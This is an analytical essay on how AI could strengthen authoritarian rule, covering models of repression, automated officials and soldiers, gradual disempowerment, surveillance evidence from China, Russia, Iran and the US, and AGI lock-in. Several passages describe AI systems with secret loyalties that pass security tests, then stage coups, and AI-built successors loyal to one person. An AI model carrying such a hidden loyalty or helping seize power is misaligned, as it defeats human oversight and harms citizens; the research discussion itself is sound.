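When both sides' costs drop from 4 to 2, the government becomes more likely to fall, but when they drop again to 1, it becomes less likely to fall. Some people concluded from protesters' use of social media in the Arab Spring that technology favors the opposition, which could have been true at the time even if it later stopped being true. If only the government's costs drop from 2 to 1, its risk of falling decreases from 32 to 22 percent. If only the opposition's costs drop, the risk rises to 44 percent, but preventive repression still increases.

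Dragu and Lupu also conclude that a government that can allow some technologies and block others is more likely to stay in power. It would welcome automated facial recognition, for example, which does little for protesters, and would want to ban technologies that only help protesters organize.

Mass shootings and mass arrests usually happen after people have taken to the streets, so they could become rarer if governments got better at preventing protests. Dragu and Lupu point out that outsiders might wrongly credit the decline to international efforts to protect human rights.

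The model shows how these incentives interact but can't show how large the effects are in real countries. It also treats the opposition as a single group that knows what it wants, and it includes the unreliability of police and soldiers in the government's costs. If AI also helps a ruler control the police and soldiers, the model's conclusions become worse for the opposition.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold, and that every threshold has a drawback for rulers. A low threshold punishes many harmless people and may anger them, while a high one misses real opponents. In a country of 50 million people with 5,000 real organizers, a system that wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would still flag about 500,000 innocent people. Someone then has to question or arrest them, and Lian (2026) observes in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile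 Problem* that the people who do this can shirk, defect or disobey.

### Watching and replacing the people who might refuse

AI can help a ruler monitor his own officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they think and do. AI tools can now combine records once kept in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

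Officials can resist being monitored by AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The bureaucrats had this leverage because the state still needed them to govern.

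A ruler who replaced them with AI would not have that problem. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors are computer-generated, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. In March 2022 an employee of another Russian channel ran onto the set of the evening news with an antiwar sign. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. The last two are plans and promises, and officials who process permits matter less to a ruler's survival than soldiers do.

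*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could replace soldiers too. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It focuses on systems better than the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Even dictators today need other people to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power through society. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems could be "singularly loyal" to one person, so that a head of state would no longer need human supporters to seize or keep power.

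Suppose a crackdown requires the cooperation of ten commanders, any one of whom could make it fail, and each is 90 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 35 percent (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If the commanders are replaced by ten copies of one AI system that is also 90 percent likely to obey, and all the copies behave alike, the chance is 90 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but this often makes refusal more dangerous for a ruler because soldiers who see others refusing may join them.

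Davidson and colleagues identify two other dangers. The first is that an AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to follow the law while serving one person. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. The second is that a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, persuade and hack its way to power. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies are best placed to do any of this, and Davidson and colleagues think it could happen even in established democracies.

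A government that can be trusted because its officials would refuse an illegal order may become less trustworthy as it replaces those officials with AI. This is a problem for the argument that states are safer holders of dangerous AI, which assumes that a government that is responsible when it gets the technology will remain so. If a coup succeeded after the officials had been replaced, foreign governments could deter the new ruler from attacking them as easily as they could the old one, but his own citizens would have lost most of their means of restraining him.

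Military automation would probably be gradual, and armies have reasons to be cautious about weapons that act without human approval. Davidson and colleagues argue, however, that competition with rivals could push armies to deploy such weapons before adequate safeguards exist. Deterrence between great powers could therefore weaken internal restraint if each government automates its army for fear of falling behind.

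### Workers, taxpayers and gradual disempowerment

Strikes and tax revolts hurt a government because it depends on the economy that ordinary people keep running. Davidson and colleagues expect strikes to lose much of their force if a ruler can replace strikers with AI workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose their influence over governments even if nobody plans a coup.

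People keep governments and economies serving human interests in two ways. They act deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike, and they have influence because governments and companies need their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. A government that neglects its people's health, education or safety therefore damages its own revenue.

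If AI does most of the work, most income will go to whoever owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mostly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to represent its citizens. People might still live well from investments or government payments while they lose influence, which would make the change hard to notice. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

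Citizens who still have the vote could use it to protect themselves, for instance by demanding a guaranteed share of the profits. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments would feel pressure to automate in order to compete. They describe a tendency but do not estimate how likely or how fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each citizen a personal share of computing power to try to preserve this kind of leverage.

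Oil states are the nearest historical comparison, since their governments can also live on income that requires few workers. In 2001, Michael Ross used data on 113 countries to show that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and suggested low taxes as one reason. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. This dispute gives some reason to doubt that a loss of tax leverage is enough by itself to produce a dictatorship, as does Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, oil states still needed human soldiers, teachers and clerks, so they do not show what would happen if a government could do without those as well.

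### Would rulers depend on their engineers instead?

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Autocrat* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that rulers who replace subordinates with AI may only trade dependence on those subordinates for dependence on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. A ruler usually cannot judge whether the engineers' work is honest. Gunitsky and Schneier compare these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguards of the Roman emperors, who deposed emperors and once auctioned off the throne.

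Engineers can betray a ruler more quietly than soldiers can. They decide which threats a surveillance system reports and whose names appear on an arrest list. In June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow, President Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier expect future rulers to get warnings of this kind of revolt through software. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay an alert by a few hours or let a recognition system fail at the right moment.

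The Russian government already makes concessions to keep its technical workers. When many of them fled after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it deferred military service for workers in the field, gave their companies tax exemptions and subsidized their mortgages. Gunitsky points out that a regime cannot know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep the whole profession content.

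Most autocracies can't build the most capable AI and would have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the United Arab Emirates' largest AI data center, so American law will apply to the companies running it. The United States has shown that it can cut off access. In June 2026 an export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

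Foreign suppliers could therefore make outside pressure more credible. Invading a country to stop a massacre might kill hundreds of people, while a supplier's government loses very little by suspending a contract, so a ruler has more reason to believe a threat to suspend one. This works only if that government cares more about stopping the massacre than about keeping the customer. Foreign helpers can also make repression easier, since they have few ties to the local population. Gunitsky mentions that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down internal revolts.

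Rulers can reduce both kinds of dependence. They can have separate teams check one another's systems, much as dictators have long set rival security services to spy on each other. They can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter them. A supplier can't switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers, though the government may still need foreign chips. The United States and China have their own AI companies and would not face this kind of pressure from abroad.

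Gunitsky and Schneier argue persuasively that rulers will still have to trust other people after automation. But dependence on engineers protects a ruler's rivals more than it protects the public. Thousands of conscripts who come from the same towns as the protesters may refuse to shoot them. A few hundred well-paid specialists, working far from the streets, are more likely to use their position to get privileges for themselves or to install a ruler they prefer. Similarly, Egypt's generals abandoned President Mubarak in 2011 and kept much of their own power. Some engineers would refuse on principle to help with a massacre, but a government that needs only a few hundred of them can choose them carefully.

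### If AI can maintain itself

The argument also assumes that AI will keep needing human staff. Gunitsky thinks it will "at least for the foreseeable future", but a prominent AI researcher told him that fully autonomous systems would come soon. The more of the programming, testing and retraining AI does, the fewer engineers a ruler needs, and the less it matters if one resigns.

Their influence would not disappear at once, because someone has to build the system before it can maintain itself. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would then design later ones. A ruler who bought such a system might be handing power to the seller. A ruler who knew this might delay replacing his generals until he could check what the system would do, and his citizens would keep some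 protection in the meantime.

Physical equipment would remain a weakness for longer. Data centers need electricity, cooling and new chips, and until robots can do all the work, some people will be able to interrupt it. A cutoff of foreign chips would take effect slowly, however, because installed chips would keep working, and a ruler facing an uprising needs his systems to last only a few weeks.

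AI might also refuse orders. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) examines how AI systems in governments and armies should respond to illegal or dangerous instructions. If the same model ran in every police department and army unit, a refusal would stop all of them at once, which human soldiers could not easily do. But whether the model refuses depends on who trains it and whether the ruler can retrain it. Davidson also warns that legal orders can produce intolerable outcomes. A model that refused only illegal orders would carry out a crackdown that a loyal legislature had approved.

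## What has AI done for surveillance and repression so far?

AI has helped some governments find and arrest protesters, and in China police facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest. Researchers have measured these effects mostly for systems that predate today's AI models. There is far less evidence on what language models have added, and almost none that any government uses AI to choose which of its own people to kill.

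### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful measurement. It compares news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which include about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies.

Police bought more AI and more cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small sign that AI can replace some of the people who might refuse an order.

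It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Unrest might stay high in those places even if the technology was suppressing some of it. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They identified the local weather conditions that tended to accompany unrest, especially on days when people were already protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more AI.

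An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. If such weather would bring eight extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would bring about six to a prefecture one standard deviation above the average. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, to about four incidents in the same example. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

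AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against one possible explanation, that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have less unrest.

The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, though it meets the threshold with some other sets of controls. The study also can't show whether people did not protest because they were afraid or because the police had already detained them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

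They also found that repression helped the industry grow. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to research by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). This spending shows that there is demand for these systems, but not whether they work.

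### More prisoners and less welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studied whom Chinese surveillance harms. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy people has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with welfare and public services. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase linked population databases, monitored the internet and tracked people's identity cards. When someone on a police blacklist booked a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

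About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared spending changes in the two groups, using data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more where the system was complete, depending on the statistical method.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves. From 2006 to 2017, the cameras were associated with about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, which is large relative to the average of 0.13. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

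Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in places with surveillance, as the theory predicts, so people who never opposed the government may also have been worse off.

By 2017 the difference in political prisoners between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data don't show which happened. Having arrested most dissidents would be a lasting success for the government, while people learning to hide would be a sign that the effect wears off.

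Little of what Xu measured was AI. The system included facial recognition only in its later years, and much of the rest was databases and ordinary cameras. The study is good evidence that better information leads to more targeted arrests, but it can't show how much AI adds.

Fewer protests and more political prisoners can go together if the police arrest organizers early, as in Dragu and Lupu's model of preventive repression.

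### How people react to being watched

Research from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on how surveillance affects ordinary people than on what the newest AI can do. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect fades as people get used to surveillance and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

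*Knowing is disturbing* (2025), which combines a survey with 50 interviews in ten places in China, finds that people think worse of the government's digital controls once they learn that the controls are used for repression. A government that advertises its surveillance to frighten people may therefore lose some support.

Fear of surveillance still keeps some people quiet. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports a survey experiment that David Karpa ran in November 2023 with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, less than two years after the government had put down mass protests there. He reminded one randomly chosen group that the government can see what people do online. The reminder made people 3.3 percentage points more likely to decline to answer questions about protest, sanctions and the war in Ukraine. It had no effect on a harmless question about working hours.

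Almost all of the effect came from people who followed foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with a statistically negligible 0.9 points among everyone else. Without the reminder, people who followed foreign media were more willing to answer than others. A message about encryption did not make people more open.

Karpa measured survey answers, not political activity, and his reminder did not depend on AI. But the experiment suggests that surveillance can silence well-informed people without any arrests. It also means that opinion polls in such countries probably overstate support for the government.

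### Xinjiang's policing platform

The worst documented abuses involving software that flags people as suspicious took place in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records and gives officers the names of people to investigate. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform and found that people could come under suspicion for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or having certain messaging apps.

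A leaked government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, shows that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two thirds of the people flagged that week were detained.

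AI's role is less clear than the platform's reputation suggests. Human Rights Watch found that some of the app's rules were simple, such as investigating a driver who was not the registered owner of the car. Officials also relied on informants and home visits, and the Communist Party's leaders decided to detain people on a huge scale. Xinjiang is evidence that a government doesn't need sophisticated AI to automate part of a mass detention campaign.

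### Russia's cameras

Facial recognition's role is easier to trace in Russia because some of the evidence appears in court files. On April 21, 2021, Moscow police let a rally for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny go ahead with few arrests. Over the following days and weeks, they went to participants' homes and detained them. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counts at least 454 such detentions after protests in 2021, 363 of them connected with the Navalny rally. A student named Artem Pugachev was jailed for ten days after turning his face towards a street camera.

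The software compares faces in the footage with passport and other photographs and estimates how similar they are. In at least two cases, the estimated similarity was only about 78 percent, including one for an activist who had been wearing a medical mask.

Officials rarely admit how they identified someone. OVD-Info found only six lower-court rulings on protest charges in 2021 that mentioned facial recognition or similar technology, so some of the 454 people may have been identified in other ways. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* draws on more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and concludes that cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. According to Reuters, courts upheld about 90 percent of the 153 guilty verdicts that people appealed.

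After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police began using the cameras to stop people before they could protest. Reuters, citing figures from OVD-Info, reports at least 141 such detentions that year, mostly on national holidays. In one case described by IPI, a press freedom organization, the Moscow metro's system flagged a journalist, Pyotr Ivanov, who had not been to any recent protests. The officers who held him for several hours did not know why.

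Russia's camera network has kept growing. *Surveillance of the population*, by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), reports that Moscow had about 230,000 cameras by 2024, a third of them connected to facial recognition. Police detained several people who had attended Navalny's funeral that March, reportedly after identifying them from video. In St. Petersburg, about 50,000 cameras reportedly have software meant to recognize ethnicity, which the city wants to use to monitor gatherings of immigrants.

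OVD-Info has counted at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters in all. That is certainly an undercount, but the same group recorded more than 19,000 detentions over antiwar protests in 2022 alone. Officers made most of those arrests through ordinary street policing, which facial recognition has so far supplemented but not replaced.

### Iran's mixture of cameras, phones and informants

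Iran's government has used technology heavily against women who don't wear a headscarf. According to AccessWDUN, UN investigators reported in March 2025 that officials used drones to watch women in public and had installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. The investigators also described Nazer, a police app that lets the public report vehicles carrying women without headscarves. The police then text a warning to the vehicle's owner, who may be fined or lose the car. Nazer relies on informants and a list of license plates, neither of which requires AI.

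Sources disagree about how well Iran can recognize faces. Holistic Resilience's *Street Surveillance and Identity Discovery in the Islamic Republic* (2025) concludes that full facial recognition "remains technically out of reach", and that the authorities instead combine camera images with phone records and identity databases. interface's *Iran's Use of Facial Recognition Software to Repress the Opposition* (2026) summarizes a German newspaper report that Iran uses Russian software to identify protesters in universities, metro stations and squares. An Iranian security researcher told The Markaz Review that the evidence pointed to a Russian program called FindFace, though nobody could confirm this on the ground. Both accounts could be partly right if the software works at some well-equipped sites but not across the country.

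The arrests that followed the protests of January 2026 are better documented. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* cites a count of 42,324 arrests by January 28. An organizer with a group that tracks detainees told AP (2026) that authorities were using footage from street cameras, shop cameras and drones to follow protesters to their homes and workplaces. The group had verified the names of more than 2,200 detainees, including 82 children, some as young as 13. CircleID reports that some protesters received text messages saying the authorities had recorded their presence at an illegal gathering.

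These sources don't show how many arrests depended on AI. Officers can identify protesters without it, by recognizing someone in a video or using phone records to place a person at a protest. The killings of January 8 and 9 required even less technology, because security forces fired into crowds.

### Language models and Chinese censorship

Chinese censorship once relied on thousands of party workers and police. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes deep learning systems that had started to help human censors and sometimes replace them. Language models could go much further than these systems because they can understand sarcastic or indirect criticism that contains no forbidden word.

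The best public evidence that someone in China is building such a system is a leaked dataset that TechCrunch described in March 2025. It contained about 133,000 pieces of text for a language model to check for politically sensitive material. Some were ordinary complaints about rural poverty or about police who demanded money from businesses. The dataset's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda. TechCrunch could not establish who had made it, and the leak does not show whether anyone suffered for what they had written.

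In February 2025, OpenAI also described banned users who had asked ChatGPT for help with code for a tool that monitored social media for protests against China in Western countries. The users said the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. That October, OpenAI described another banned user who wanted help drafting a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. A proposal is weak evidence of a working system, but these cases show what some people connected with Chinese security work want from language models.

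The Chinese government does not seem to trust language models completely, though this may change as they improve. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that China's rules require people to review politically sensitive functions of generative AI services. No public study has yet measured how language models affect arrests or protest in China the way Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition.

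### Commercial data and AI in the United States

Democracies use some similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds agencies reusing administrative data for policing and officials ignoring rules on human oversight in both democracies and autocracies. Six cases can't show how common these problems are, and the paper acknowledges large gaps in public knowledge of such systems.

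American federal agencies can buy data that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had bought phone location data without following privacy rules. One employee had used such data to track coworkers. In April 2025 ICE awarded the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help choose and track people for deportation. There is little public information on how many arrests the system has led to.

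ICE officers use a facial recognition phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people on the street and compare their faces with government photographs. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported in January 2026 that it had given two different names for the same detained woman, both wrong.

AI played a smaller role in the clearest case of political repression than early reports implied. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. The government then detained several students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian activism. But when university professors sued, an official testified that most of the names his team had examined came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. The trial gave little reason to think that AI had found the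 people arrested, though they were victims of a policy against dissent. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the right to free speech.

Thousands of local police departments use Flock Safety's license plate readers, one of the systems that Sania and colleagues study, and can search one another's cameras. In late 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that more than 50 American agencies had run searches connected with protests. No single official had to decide to build a national system for tracking protesters' cars. Sania and colleagues argue that such fragmented systems deserve more attention because responsibility is so divided that nobody has to answer for misuse.

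### Drones and automated targeting

Governments have used armed drones against people in their own countries, but human operators have usually chosen the targets. In December 2023, a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 villagers at a religious gathering, in what the army called a mistake. In January 2022, an Ethiopian drone strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for civilians displaced by the war in Tigray. There is no public evidence that AI selected the targets in either strike.

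The closest thing to an exception is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons against retreating rebel fighters the year before. The weapons included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which can attack without a connection to its operator. The panel did not say clearly whether the Kargu-2 had chosen any targets by itself or killed anyone.

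The best-documented use of AI to select people for killing comes from Gaza, so it is not strictly domestic. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. It reported that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds approving a target, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its system was a database that helped analysts cross-check information.

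The people of Gaza are not Israeli citizens, and Israel was at war with Hamas, so Lavender is not evidence about how a government treats its own people. But a government with enough data could use the same technique on a rebellious province.

### The calibration dilemma

Lavender's error rate illustrates how any threshold for suspicion either flags innocent people or misses real opponents. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

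The table shows what moving the threshold might do in a country of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are organizing against the government. The test in the second row is 99 percent accurate and flags roughly 101,000 people in all. The error rates in the other rows are invented.

| Threshold for suspicion | Organizers found | Organizers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organizers as a share of those flagged |
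|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 999 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 100,000 | 1% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Very high | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between these settings, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials in China have to prevent protests to meet their superiors' targets, so they treat too many people as suspects. When that causes a backlash, Beijing loosens control. Their main example is the end of China's "zero Covid" policy. Protests against lockdowns spread across the country in November 2022, and the government lifted most restrictions on December 7.

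The example fits the general pattern, but it is weak evidence about AI and a weaker argument than the arithmetic. The lockdowns were a public health policy, not a system for predicting dissent, and economic damage and a very infectious variant of the virus would have put pressure on the government even without the protests.

### Would better models remove the dilemma?

Better models can miss fewer organizers while also flagging fewer innocent people. If a new system still found 990 of the 1,000 organizers but flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, the number of innocent suspects would fall from about 100,000 to about 1,000. About half of the people it flagged would then be organizers.

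Language models might achieve much of this by checking the results of a cruder test. If officers spent two working days on each of the 101,000 suspects, the job would occupy about 900 officers for a year. A language model could read the suspects' messages in far less time. If this second check was also 99 percent accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 980 organizers and 1,000 innocent people under suspicion.

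In practice, the two tests would often make the same mistakes. Both could misidentify a journalist who talks to many activists as an organizer. The software would also have to learn from past police records, which include many people whom officers wrongly suspected. Organizers would change their behavior to avoid detection, and some of next month's protesters would not yet have decided to protest.

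Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that better engineering won't remove the dilemma. But a ruler doesn't need to remove it, because wrongly arresting 1,000 people is much less likely to start a revolt than wrongly arresting 100,000.

The dilemma also matters less if the government can punish innocent people without much trouble for itself. False alarms restrain a government only when the people they harm, or others who sympathize with them, can cause it trouble. A threatening text message to 100,000 people is cheap and may frighten the right 990. In Xinjiang the government imprisoned people for harmless behavior on a vast scale, and the Uyghurs had little power to stop it.

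Finding people who have already protested is easier than predicting who will. If software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, comparing a protester's face with 10 million passport photographs would produce about 100 false matches. But the police can first narrow the search with phone records, as a computer vision specialist explained to OVD-Info. If only 20,000 people were near the protest, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.2. Today's systems are therefore much more dangerous to someone who has already joined a protest than to an organizer the police have never noticed.

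## Could AI keep a regime in power indefinitely?

AI could help many dictators stay in power longer, but to last indefinitely, a regime would have to survive everything that has brought down earlier ones, including the death of its ruler. A regime is entrenched when it is so secure that the usual causes of downfall no longer threaten it. Most ousted dictators were removed by their own colleagues, so a ruler who wants to entrench his regime has to control his allies as well as the public.

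### How dictators have lost power

Dictators have to control the public and also share power with the elites who help them rule, as Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. His data suggest that the elites are more dangerous. About two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and coups account for most of those cases:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
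|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the Cold War, coups have come to account for a smaller share of exits from power and popular protest for a larger one. Protest is still a threat. In the Journal of Democracy in January 2026, Erica Chenoweth and Matthew Cebul described youth uprisings from Peru to Madagascar to Nepal. In Madagascar, the president fled in October 2025 after an army unit joined the protesters, and the unit's colonel took power. A researcher could reasonably count that as either an uprising or a coup.

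AI could make traditional coups much harder. A plotter has to recruit other officers, and each approach may expose the plot. If each of ten approaches has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the plot stays secret 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If AI surveillance raises that chance to 20 percent, the plot stays secret only 11 percent of the time. Fewer officers would then try, since *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups, finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether anyone attempts one.

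But a coup might also need fewer plotters if the army is automated. If two people could take over its command system, their plot would stay secret 64 percent of the time even at the higher risk. Davidson and colleagues describe this danger of AI-enabled coups, which threatens dictators as well as democracies.

AI's effect on the other causes is mixed. Police use of AI in China seems to have reduced unrest, but not by enough to rule out uprisings. Automation could reduce the pressure to democratize by making the ruler less dependent on workers and taxpayers. Cameras help bodyguards protect the ruler, but cheap autonomous drones could make assassination easier.

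Even if AI removed most of these causes, a regime would be far from permanent. Suppose a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling each year, split among the causes in the same proportions as in the table. It would last about 10 years on average. If AI prevented every coup, the yearly risk would be about 3.2 percent and the average 31 years. If only foreign intervention remained, the risk would be 0.5 percent and the average 200 years, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be under 1 percent. The yearly risk would have to be below 0.07 percent for the regime to have an even chance of lasting that long.

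This calculation treats the fall of a leader as the fall of the regime, but a coup often replaces the leader and leaves the regime in place. Even when the regime does change, another autocracy may take over, as happened in about half of the regime changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010. A population could therefore remain under tyranny for generations even if no single regime is permanent.

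### The problem of succession

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. These regimes try to control nearly every part of people's lives, which is far more than most dictators attempt. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Caplan argues that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism ended because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao lost the will to continue it.

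Caplan quotes his explanation, the "totalitarian dilemma", on his blog at Econlib (2005). A regime outlives its founder only if his successors share his commitment. Isolating them from freer countries would help preserve that commitment, but an isolated country falls dangerously behind its rivals. If the regime learns from those rivals instead, its future leaders see how much better other people live and may stop believing in the system.

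Soviet history fits this well. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a Soviet legislator, visited a supermarket in Houston and later wrote that the full shelves made him despair for his own people. In 1991 he led the government of Russia as the Soviet Union broke up.

However, succession rarely brings down an ordinary autocracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and in 92 percent of cases the regime survived. A regime can survive and still become much milder, as China's did after Mao, so this finding doesn't refute Caplan. But it suggests that a ruler's death offers most populations less hope than Caplan's argument might imply.

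North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. Its leadership has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, without becoming noticeably milder. The government keeps most foreign influences out and has accepted severe poverty as a result. Its nuclear weapons also make falling behind less dangerous, since a richer country can't easily conquer it. A secure deterrent therefore gives a regime one way out of the dilemma.

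Caplan worried most about technology that solves the problem of succession and about movement towards world government, which would leave people no freer countries to compare with their own. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He described this figure as guesswork and repeated it on Econlib (2008).

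### Could AI preserve a ruler's goals after his death?

When Caplan wrote, extending the ruler's life was a likely technical solution to succession. With AI, machines might instead continue to enforce the ruler's wishes after he dies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the fullest argument for this in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can. "Lock-in" is their term for making some feature of society almost certain to persist for a very long time.

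The argument that AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely begins with its ability to preserve a ruler's aims. A ruler can write down his aims, but later officials may misread the text or ignore it, as they have with many constitutions. An AI system with an accurate model of his aims could apply them to situations he never imagined. Because the system is digital, its operators could keep exact copies and compare them regularly to find and repair damage.

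Suppose the operators keep seven copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and restore all seven to the majority version every year. An error would become the majority version only if at least four copies failed in the same way in the same year. The chance of that is about 35 × 0.001^4, or 35 in a trillion, per year. Over a million years, the risk would be about 1 in 30,000. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so the operators would want to keep the copies in different places and on different kinds of hardware.

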